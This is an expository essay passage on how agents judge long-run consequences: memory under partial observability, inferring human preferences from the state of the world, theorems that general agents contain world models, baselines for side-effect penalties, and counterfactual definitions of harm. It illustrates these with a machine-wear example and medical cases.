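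A memoryless agent may also never reach its goal. In Kaelbling's example, an agent leaving an office for the printer may end up in either of two stretches of hall that look alike but need different moves. If it always makes the same move in the hall, it may never arrive, so the average number of steps to the printer is infinite. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states, two of which look the same. To get from the first to the third, the agent must take action a in one of the lookalike states and action b in the other. Every deterministic memoryless policy therefore fails, but one that picks its actions at random succeeds with probability one.

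A guarantee of reaching the goal with probability one doesn't limit how long the agent takes or how much damage it does on the way. If a wrong action in Cifuentes's example only wastes a step, the random agent needs four steps on average, compared with two for an agent that knows where it started and remembers its moves. If a wrong action could break something permanently, acting at random might be much worse than standing still. Cifuentes also points out that when a goal concerns hidden states, an agent may reach it without realising, so it can succeed in this sense without assessing consequences.

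Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is hard too. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman (1994) with proving the problem NP-hard, which means that every known method that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the problem grows. The agent can't choose its action for each observation separately, because each choice changes which hidden states are likely behind the other observations. With two actions and fifty observations, there are about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies to compare.

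These are worst cases. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, and that some learning methods often find good ones.

Hidden wear can mislead an agent when it evaluates its actions as well as when it chooses them. Suppose the factory replaces each stopped machine with a sound one, and a learning program that sees only the light chooses at random between running hard and running gently. The program uses Q-learning, a method that values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the observation that follows. Whether the light is on tomorrow depends on whether the machine is already worn, which today's action cannot change. Both actions therefore lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, but a hard day earns more. According to the formula that Singh and colleagues derive for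 what Q-learning converges to under hidden states, the program will prefer running hard, however much a stoppage costs.

The program errs because it judges each action by the next observation. Singh and colleagues point out that one can also estimate a policy's value by averaging the total rewards that follow it, which doesn't require the Markov property. If a factory's managers used coin tosses to decide which machines to run hard and which to run gently for a year, they could compare the totals and learn which policy was worse without detecting wear, but they still wouldn't know which of today's machines was about to stop.

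### Comparing two readings

Even a very small memory can remove an ambiguity. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. The concentration of food around it at one moment doesn't show whether it is swimming towards the source or away from it, so two cells can sense the same concentration when one is heading for more food and the other for less.

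Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tethered cells by their flagella, the rotating filaments that drive them, and recorded how the rotation changed when they altered the concentration of a chemical. The cells responded to the difference between the concentration over the last second and that over the three seconds before. When the concentration is rising, a free cell delays its next tumble, so it keeps swimming in a good direction for longer. Mutants with a defect in the chemical modification of their receptors still responded to the concentration over the last second, but didn't compare it with the earlier concentration.

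The cell doesn't need a map or a belief state, but its method works only because conditions that improve for a few seconds usually keep improving in the same direction. Comparing today's light with yesterday's would be useless for the machine, because the light shows "running" on both days until it is too late. The operator has to remember what he did, because the light doesn't show it.

### Traces of the past in the present

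The bacterium's memory consists of chemical groups attached to its receptors, so it is part of the cell's present state. This suggests an objection to the contrast between present and past. Tree rings, tyre marks and scratches on a casing can all be seen now, and an agent that examined the present closely enough might recover much of the history it never witnessed.

The objection holds for the ring, but only if the agent already knows how traces form. Suppose each of the three positions has a lamp that lights when the ring is there and stays warm for one step afterwards. An agent that sees the ring at B and feels warmth at A can tell from a single snapshot that the ring is moving clockwise, provided it knows that the lamps cool down after use. If the lamps instead warmed up one step before the ring arrived, the same snapshot would mean that the ring was moving anticlockwise.

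Wyart, Botstein and Wingreen (2010), in *Evaluating Gene Expression Dynamics Using Pairwise RNA FISH Data*, found a biological version of this. Each of their snapshots counts the mRNA molecules, the working copies of genes, that two genes have produced in a cell. mRNA lasts for a while after a gene becomes inactive, so, like the warm lamp, it can be evidence of recent activity. Using simulated data, they showed that a collection of such snapshots can be enough to reconstruct cycles and switches in gene activity. They did this by assuming a form for the dynamics and fitting the model's parameters to the snapshots, so the result is compatible with the limits that Weinreb and colleagues describe.

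An ambitious use of traces is to infer what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact, even though Alice has been walking around the room. Most careless ways of moving through the room would have broken the vase, so she probably cares about it.

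Their algorithm considers possible reward functions for Alice, described by parameters θ, and asks how probable each one makes the present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all pasts that end in s₀

The probability of each past is the product of its transition probabilities and the probabilities that Alice would choose each action if she pursued her reward θ sensibly but imperfectly. The algorithm picks the θ that best explains the present, given some prior expectations, and the robot then combines that reward with its instructions.

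The operator could use the same reasoning on the machine. Suppose he arrives at a factory, learns that a machine was sound twenty days ago, and sees that its light is on. The light had a 71.5% chance of still being on if his predecessor always ran the machine gently, and a 3.3% chance if the predecessor always ran it hard. Starting from even odds, he should now be about 96% sure that it was run gently, and he might infer that the predecessor wanted it to last. But both percentages depend on the transition probabilities in the handbook, and without those, the light being on doesn't favour either explanation.

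Shah and colleagues' method uses the present state in place of a record of what Alice did, but it still assumes that the robot knows the dynamics, or how the environment works. Without that knowledge, the robot could hardly tell whether people had created some feature of the present state. Shah and colleagues say that a robot cannot learn the dynamics from a single state. They suggest that it could learn a model while acting and revise its view of people's preferences as the model improves.

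Given that knowledge, the method worked in most of the small simulated environments tested. The robot avoided the vase. In another test, it had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and harvested apples. In a third, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing, and the robot inferred that it should keep the train powered. Two simpler methods that penalise side effects failed this test when the instructions didn't mention the train, because they counted using a battery as a side effect to avoid.

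The robot broke a vase that stood far from Alice's route. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been there. If it assumed too short a time, it learned little, since almost anything can survive a step or two. Similarly, after two days the light is still on with probability 0.994 under gentle running and 0.94 under hard running, so seeing it on barely helps tell the two apart. If the robot assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning tasks, because it would infer that someone who had collected only two apples in a hundred steps didn't want apples very much.

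*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places the method in a more general theory in which many kinds of behaviour count as choices that reveal a person's goals. It treats the state the robot finds as an implicit choice from all the states people could have left behind. Each possible state stands for the courses of action that could have ended in it, all equally probable. This simplifies the sum over pasts, but the robot must still know which courses of action lead to which states.

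Shah and colleagues add that some valuable features of the present aren't the result of anyone's effort. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did nothing to put it there, so a robot that looked for signs of human effort wouldn't infer that they care about it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots that could become important for more capable systems.

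## Whether acting well in the long run requires a model of the world

Every way of judging consequences described so far requires knowing how the environment works. Acting well may require much less knowledge, as in the speed governor example. If running the machine gently is the best policy, an operator can follow it without having read the handbook.

Many things serve long-run ends without a model of the world. A thermostat keeps the pipes from freezing all winter by comparing the present temperature with a setting. People pull their hands back from a hot stove before they have thought about burns. A trained policy can be a fixed list of responses to sensor readings. In each case, an engineer, natural selection or training selected the useful responses beforehand.

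Richens and colleagues trace the general form of this view to Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. On their account, he held that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that keep sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations of the world. They grant that the success of *model-free* agents, which learn without building an explicit model, largely supports his view, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway.

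A good policy may reveal very little about the environment. Suppose it is best to run a machine in good condition gently when a day of hard running has a 20% chance of wearing it. Gentle running is still best if that chance is 60%, because more wear only makes hard running worse. The operator can follow this rule without knowing the chance of wear, and nobody could work it out by watching him. But the rule doesn't help if the owner has a different goal, such as getting a worn machine for training the mechanics or as much output as possible before Friday. Whether acting well requires a model may therefore depend on how many different things the agent has to do well.

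### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to settle the matter: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, such as a thermostat.

Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby then interpreted that policy as a model in which each state is represented by the action taken in it. But a deterministic policy can prescribe the same action in every state. By this standard, the operator who always runs his machine gently has a model of it, even though he treats a sound machine and a worn one the same way.

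Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that many artificial systems perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove a different version of the theorem, in which an observer can interpret any agent that can perform a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer imposes this model from outside, and the model may be trivial. This is how they account for the systems that seem to have no model.

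This may be a good account of what people mean when they say a thermostat has beliefs. It doesn't help much with long-run harm, because an agent with a trivial model may not be able to predict what an unfamiliar action would do.

### What an agent must be able to do

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The world model must match the true environment to within a stated error, and the result does not depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the agent.

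Their simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of such sub-goals to achieve in order. A *composite goal* is achieved by completing any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

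The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would get the fault repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

The agent sees the full state and has a deterministic policy. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. It must also be possible to get from every state to every other. This last assumption excludes the machine as described so far, because a stopped machine never runs again. It also excludes any other irreversible harm, which is a serious restriction for a theorem about the long run. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the factory replaces each stopped machine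 with a sound one overnight.

Under these assumptions, Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for n greater than 1.

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or choices and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose someone wants to learn, just from the operator's choices, how likely a hard day is to wear a sound machine. The true figure is 20%. The machine in front of him today happens to be worn, so it makes no difference to the machine how he runs it, and he can use today's action as a signal. He gets a goal with two alternatives:

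- Run the machine hard today. Then, on the first ten occasions when you run a sound machine hard, see it wear at most k times.
- Run the machine gently today. Then, on the first ten such occasions, see it wear more than k times.

The operator can't influence how many of those ten hard days cause wear, so if he is sensible he will pick the likelier alternative today. The number of times the machine wears follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. With k at 1, the chance of wear at most once is 37.6%, so he should run the machine gently. With k at 2, the chance of wear at most twice is 67.8%, so he should run it hard. An operator who always chooses correctly switches between these two values of k only if the chance of wear on a hard day is between about 16% and 26%, so the observer can infer that range from the switch without looking at the machine.

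With a hundred occasions instead of ten, he switches at 20, which narrows the range to between 19.6% and 20.6%. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

An operator who makes mistakes can switch slightly too early or too late. If his δ is 0.5, he may choose an alternative that is half as likely as the other, so he could switch anywhere from 18 to 22. His switching point still reveals the 20% to within two percentage points, even if he succeeds only half as often as possible.

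Each occasion involves two sub-goals, running a sound machine hard and getting the required result. Together with today's signal, a hundred occasions make a goal of depth 201. Putting P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 201 into the formula gives √(0.32/180), or about 0.042. Some other cases are:

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
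| 20% | 0.1 | 21 | 13.3 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 201 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2,001 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 20,001 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 201 | 0.33 |

The formula is conservative, since with a δ of 0.1 and a hundred occasions, the operator would in fact have to switch at exactly 20. The fourth row shows that even an agent with 1% of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it keeps up that rate on very long goals.

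The last row is more worrying because the possible error is more than three times the probability itself. If a hard day had one chance in a thousand of wrecking the building, the operator's choices in this test would be the same as if it had none. Richens and colleagues note that agents with some failure rate or a limited depth need not learn low-probability transitions. Much of the long-run harm that people worry about comes from unlikely events, so an agent could meet a demanding standard of general competence without learning the transitions that matter most.

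### Information in a policy and its use

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent, meaning one that can handle many long goals, has learned a model of its environment's transition probabilities, however its designers trained it. If an environment's dynamics are too hard to learn, no agent can be guaranteed to do well at long tasks there. The proof uses only about n of the composite goals, so the agent doesn't need to be good at all of them for the result to hold.

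The theorem shows that the agent must contain the information in the model, and that somebody or something must have obtained it. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. For example, an engineer could work out the right first action for every value of k and store the answers in a table. A device that looked them up would meet the theorem's conditions on these goals, and an observer could recover the 20% from it, but the device would never have predicted anything.

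The theorem does not apply to a robot that only avoids obstacles by reflex, so it weakens Brooks's position less than it may seem. But a robot that can do any of a thousand long errands must hold a good deal of information about its surroundings, whether or not anyone designed it to.

### Agents with uneven abilities

Real agents probably don't have a single failure rate for all goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents without one in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and applied a simpler version of their procedure with goals of depth 10 to 600.

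The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, however long they were trained, so the theorem placed no useful limit on the error. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. After 500 steps of training, the average error was 0.17 using goals of depth 10 and 0.155 using goals of depth 600. After 10,000 steps, these errors were 0.066 and 0.031. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of n, where n was now the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

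These agents learned explicit models of transition probabilities from their experience and planned with them, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one can extract a model from behaviour, even when the behaviour is uneven, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one. The errors hardly changed beyond a depth of 200, probably because the procedure was by then recovering the agents' own models, including their mistakes.

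In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) base an objection on the unevenness of real agents. They consider deterministic policies that respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that if goals can be arbitrarily long, any such policy that is not optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some goal.

This can easily happen, for example when the operator's task is to run a sound machine hard on one day and gently on a later day. If he sees the machine's condition but doesn't remember what he has done, then under a fixed policy he does the same thing whenever the machine is sound, so he never succeeds.

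This doesn't refute Theorem 1, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth and allows the agent to use its history. The goals in the wear example are also easier for an agent without memory. The operator only has to give the right signal with the worn machine and run every sound machine hard. He can do both from the present state and a note of the goal, so an agent that senses only the present can still have a policy that reveals the transition probabilities.

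Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent one transition at a time. If it has a failure rate of δ, below 0.5, on goals that isolate a single transition, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the 20% chance of wear, with δ at 0.1 and n at 201, this limit is 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.2. The second term doesn't shrink as goals get longer, so Theorem 1 gives the tighter limit for very long goals. A larger drawback is that the certification procedure compares the agent's behaviour with the true probability, or a good estimate of it, which must already be known. An auditor can therefore use it to find which parts of a familiar environment an agent handles accurately, but not to learn the probabilities in an unfamiliar one.

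In a simulated maze of 625 positions, an agent with an incomplete model reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. When a similar task depended on transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Its performance on the first task would have been a poor predictor of its performance on the second.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct an imaginary environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. For example, an operator who runs his machine hard every day looks sensible to anyone who believes that hard running does no damage. An observer therefore has to check that an agent succeeds in the real environment before inferring anything about that environment from the agent's choices.

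### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 places no useful limit on the error when n is 1. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that this is due to the agents' short-sightedness rather than a weakness in the proof. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", its policy leaves every value from 0 to 1 possible for any transition probability.

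Knowing such a policy requires only a list of the best action for each current state and each set of target states. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every action is equally good for every target, so any list is correct. This is true whatever the probabilities of those effects are. An observer who has only the list therefore can't rule out an environment like this, or any value for any single probability.

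The argument also works when actions make a difference. One can give all actions the same arbitrary probabilities and mix in a tiny share of each action's true probabilities. The best actions are then the same as in the true environment, but the probabilities can still be almost anything.

The theorem is compatible with a short-sighted agent having a model. An operator who knows the handbook by heart but cares only about tomorrow makes the same choices as one who has memorised the list. These choices can still be informative. If the operator runs a sound machine gently when the goal is to have a sound machine tomorrow, gentle running must preserve the machine at least as often as hard running does. We may be able to rank the two actions from his choices without learning how likely wear is under either.

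A ranking of actions by their results tomorrow can be useless for next month. If the target is to have the machine running tomorrow, a sound machine will meet it under both actions, because it can't stop within a day. The operator can therefore choose either, and his choice doesn't depend on the stoppages that a hard day causes later.

### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes extends the main theorem to agents that choose at random. Such agents can do fairly well while revealing nothing. In the wear example, an operator who tosses a coin between the two alternatives has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the true probability of wear. The proof therefore requires a δ below 0.5. Its limit on the error is also looser, at 6.6 percentage points for a hundred occasions and a δ of 0.1.

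Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. One can ask the operator to choose between seeing a sound machine wear on the next hard day and seeing it survive a given number of hard days in a row. The probability of surviving seven days is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, slightly higher than the 20% chance of immediate wear. For eight days it is about 17%. An operator who always picks the likelier outcome will therefore switch from survival to wear at eight days, which shows that the chance of wear is between 18.8% and 20.3%. With goals of this kind, the error falls roughly as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in Theorem 1.

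### Agents that cannot see the state

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. For example, an agent that never sees any difference between a sound machine and a worn one must still know how often one turns into the other.

This is because the goals have no deadline. After giving today's signal, the operator can run the machine at random for as long as necessary. He will eventually have run a sound machine hard a hundred times, just as a random policy eventually succeeded in the three-state example, and he doesn't need to know which days those were. Only his first choice requires any knowledge, and it depends only on the probability of wear.

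The goals also refer to the machine's true condition rather than to what the operator sees, so he can achieve one without realising it. In a completely unobservable environment, he couldn't have learned the probability from his own observations. If he chooses correctly for every k, the information must have come from somewhere else, such as the handbook. The theorem describes what such an agent must contain, but doesn't show that an agent could learn this from experience.

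If goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For instance, when all states produce the same observation, every policy does equally well at such goals, whatever the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases, such as the machine's light. Such goals matter for harm because people may judge an agent by what its sensors register, and an agent can then do perfectly by that measure while knowing nothing about damage its sensors miss.

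Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues study a setting with discounted rewards, where an agent loses reward by wandering at random. Their agent faces several versions of an environment and doesn't know which one it is in, like the observer of the clockwise and anticlockwise rings. They prove that if two versions need different actions in the same visible state, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memories in each.

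One test used a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent sees its position and whether its goal is at the upper or lower end, but not whether the controls for up and down are swapped, as they are in one version of the task. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, agents with memory 75% to 88%, and a memoryless agent that was told which version it was in 100%. The 19% makes memory look more important than it is, because an agent without memory could succeed 50% of the time by always committing to one arm. Conflicting experience in training kept the memoryless agent from settling on either arm, and it often dithered until time ran out.

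Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could identify which version an agent was in from the agent's internal state. It could not when the agents first reached the fork. After the agents with memory had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time. For the memoryless agent, its accuracy stayed at 50%.

A second program could also use one agent's memory to predict where each move at the fork would lead, with an error of 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. This fits another of their theorems, that a memory good enough to value certain one-step test goals also contains an approximate transition model for the agent's present situation.

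### What follows for the four operators

In case 1, the operator has the handbook, so we don't need a theorem to show that he has a model. Once he has a rule for each condition of the machine, he needs the handbook again only if the purpose changes.

The theorems matter most in case 2, where the operator sees the machine's condition but nobody has given him the probabilities. If he reliably succeeds at many different goals that take many steps, his policy contains good estimates of the likelier transitions. He then has much of the information he needs to assess long-run consequences, though he might be unable to use it for a prediction and might know nothing of rare disasters. If he only follows one good rule for one purpose, his success is not evidence that he has a model of the world.

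In case 3, the theorems don't remove the operator's need for a memory or some visible trace of the past. Cifuentes's result avoids this need only by using goals that have no deadline and that the operator can achieve without ever finding out whether the machine is worn.

In case 4, short-sighted choices don't show whether the operator has a model. The natural test is to give him a goal with several steps and a reason to care about it. If he does well at enough such goals, the information was available to him, and the only reason it hadn't affected his choices was that he gave little weight to later days.

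## How a change in the future is counted as harm or benefit

Running a machine in sound condition hard for a day, rather than gently, adds 15.3 percentage points to the chance that it will have stopped by day ten. To count this change as a harm or a benefit, someone has to decide how good each state of the machine is, and for whom. The owner loses output when the machine stops, but a dealer in spare parts may gain, and a school for mechanics may want a worn machine.

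Suppose only the owner's earnings matter, a gentle day earns 100, and the operator will run the machine gently from tomorrow on. If later earnings count in full, the extra wear from a hard day costs 900, because the machine loses nine days of running time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wear costs about 100. A hard day that earns 300 is therefore a harm to the owner without discounting and a benefit with it, although the predictions are the same.

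This calculation also depends on comparing the hard day with a gentle one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) points out that good and bad mean something only relative to a reference. This reference, the *baseline*, is the course of events with which one compares an action's results.

### Three baselines

Much of the work on baselines comes from attempts to stop programs from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase that their instructions didn't mention. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the program's reward whenever it changes the environment, but the designer then has to define what counts as a change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for defining a change in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares.

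The *starting state* baseline compares the present with how things were when the agent began, so it can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. It could have reached its goal just as quickly without interfering.

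The *inaction* baseline compares the present with what would exist if the agent had never acted. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

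The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the latest action with doing nothing at that step alone. The program is penalized only once for lifting the vase, so it has no reason to put it back. However, this baseline is too lenient when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a program driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the program is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

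The same difficulty arises if the machine keeps yesterday's speed until somebody turns the dial. If it ran hard yesterday and the operator does nothing, it runs hard again today. By this standard, an operator who never touches the dial again does no harm, even if he wears out the machine within a week.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, trace the three baselines to different assumptions about where good conditions come from. The starting state is a sensible baseline if someone has already arranged things well. The inaction baseline is suitable if processes already under way will arrange them well. Stepwise inaction accounts for people and processes that keep responding to what the agent does.

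The transition probabilities don't determine which assumption is right, and the choice often depends on the purpose of the comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The proposal's baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision.

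### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson argue that the comparison used so far, between two probability distributions, can miss something people care about. They illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but treatment 2 kills some who would have recovered without it.

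They start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not done it. For an action a with outcome y and a default action ā, they define the amount of harm as

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā | a, y) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

This formula leaves out background facts about the person. The sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default might have produced, U is how good an outcome is for the person, and the maximum means that only better alternatives count. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

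If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm to a patient who dies after treatment 2 is 0.5, because the patient would have had a 50% chance of surviving untreated. Treatment 2 has a 20% chance of ending in death, so its expected harm before the outcome is known is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
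|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, the same as the gain in survival. Richens, Beard and Thompson prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make an agent more reluctant to cause harm, they replace U with U − λh, where λ is the strength of its aversion.

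Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In one example, Alice has a risky investment, and her assistant can multiply it by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, because its penalty also covers market swings that the assistant did not cause. If the penalty is large enough, this assistant shrinks or cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

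### Agents that ignore counterfactuals

Giving a worse score to deaths after treatment 2, without using counterfactuals, works only as long as treatment 2 remains the dangerous one. Suppose the manufacturer changes both drugs, so that treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 never kills anyone. Overall survival is still 80% for each. An agent with the old scores will choose treatment 1, even after retraining on the new data, because the survival rates are equal and deaths after treatment 2 still score worse.

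Richens, Beard and Thompson call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful policy optimal. The result requires a default action and at least two others, and the person's preferences among them must depend on how things turn out.

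The theorem shows that a dangerous change exists, but not how likely it is. It is also weaker for an agent that maximises the person's own expected utility. Such an agent never picks an action with a lower expected utility than another, so by this definition it can do strict harm only when two actions are exactly tied. Breaking ties in favour of less harm would prevent that. Agents with other objectives can do more harm. In a modified model of the drug aripiprazole, an agent that avoided variable outcomes chose doses that were less effective and more harmful than the dose with the highest expected utility.

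In the unmodified model, which comes from a meta-analysis of clinical trials, a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%. These figures depend on how the model links a patient's responses to different doses, and that link can't be checked in a trial that gives each patient only one dose.

### A definition based on causes

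Measuring harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise gives odd results when there is a backup cause. Suppose an operator wrecks a machine at noon, and a colleague would otherwise have wrecked it at one o'clock. By the evening the owner is no worse off than if the operator had stayed at home, so by this measure the operator did no harm. The measure can also count a failure to help as harm. If the default is that a supplier gives a factory a free spare part each year, stopping counts as harming the factory.

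*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) bases its definition of harm on a theory of actual causation, which aims to identify the event that caused an outcome. It also replaces the default action with a default level of utility. As Richens, Beard and Thompson summarise the simplest case, an action is harmful if it leaves a person below that level and any other available action would have left them better off. If the factory's default level is just a working machine, the supplier who keeps the spare part does no harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the approach to measure how much harm an action caused.

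Richens, Beard and Thompson object that the causal definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that nobody can compute it except for simple models, which excludes their drug example. They handle backup causes with a more complicated formula that follows the path from action to outcome. Both definitions need a judgement from outside the model about either what the agent would normally do or how well off the person should normally be.

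### Whether unobservable outcomes should guide decisions

No patient can both take a drug and not take it, so nobody observes the comparison on which counterfactual harm depends. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call it "dangerously misguided" to use such comparisons in treatment decisions, as Judea Pearl and collaborators have proposed. Dawid also describes the counterfactual analysis as "utterly meaningless" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023). Dawid and Senn recommend standard statistical decision theory, in which a doctor considers only the outcomes expected under each treatment.

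The two treatments show how serious the difficulty is. A trial would find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug, so a doctor who had only these results couldn't tell which drug was killing people. The usual reply is that the data still limit the possibilities. If an outcome is either good or bad, the chance that a person gets a bad outcome from a and would have had a good one from ā satisfies

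max{0, P(bad | a) − P(bad | ā)} ≤ P(harm) ≤ min{P(bad | a), P(good | ā)}

This gives a range of 0% to 20% for both drugs, so the limits don't help the doctor choose between them, even though the true figures are 0% and 10%.

The operator has the same problem with the machine, even if he has the handbook. The chance that the machine has stopped by day two is 6.0% after a hard first day and 0.6% after a gentle one. The chance that it has stopped because of the hard day, and would otherwise still be running, is therefore between 5.4% and 6.0%. That range widens to 15.3% to 28.0% by day ten and 10.7% to 52.3% by day thirty. The handbook gives the probabilities for each action, but not whether a machine that stopped after one would also have stopped after the other. Judging counterfactual harm can thus require more than the full state and the exact transition model.

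Extra data can sometimes narrow the range for the probability of harm to a single figure, for example when a trial is combined with records of what patients chose for themselves. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that if this figure is above zero, then within each group of patients who would have chosen the same treatment, the drug either can't harm anyone or can't benefit anyone. A doctor who asks patients what they would have chosen can therefore treat one group and leave the other untreated. The doctor would reach the same decision from average outcomes within each group, without any counterfactuals.

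Dawid and Senn also warn that doctors could do real harm by adopting the counterfactual approach, and *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) explains how. When the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general let more people die than one that simply minimises deaths. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available and λ is 4. Its score is 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, below the 0.5 for no treatment, so the doctor withholds it and 50% of patients die instead of 20%. Accepting these extra deaths is a moral choice, which someone may make if they think that killing is much worse than letting die.

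Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a further problem with three options for latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

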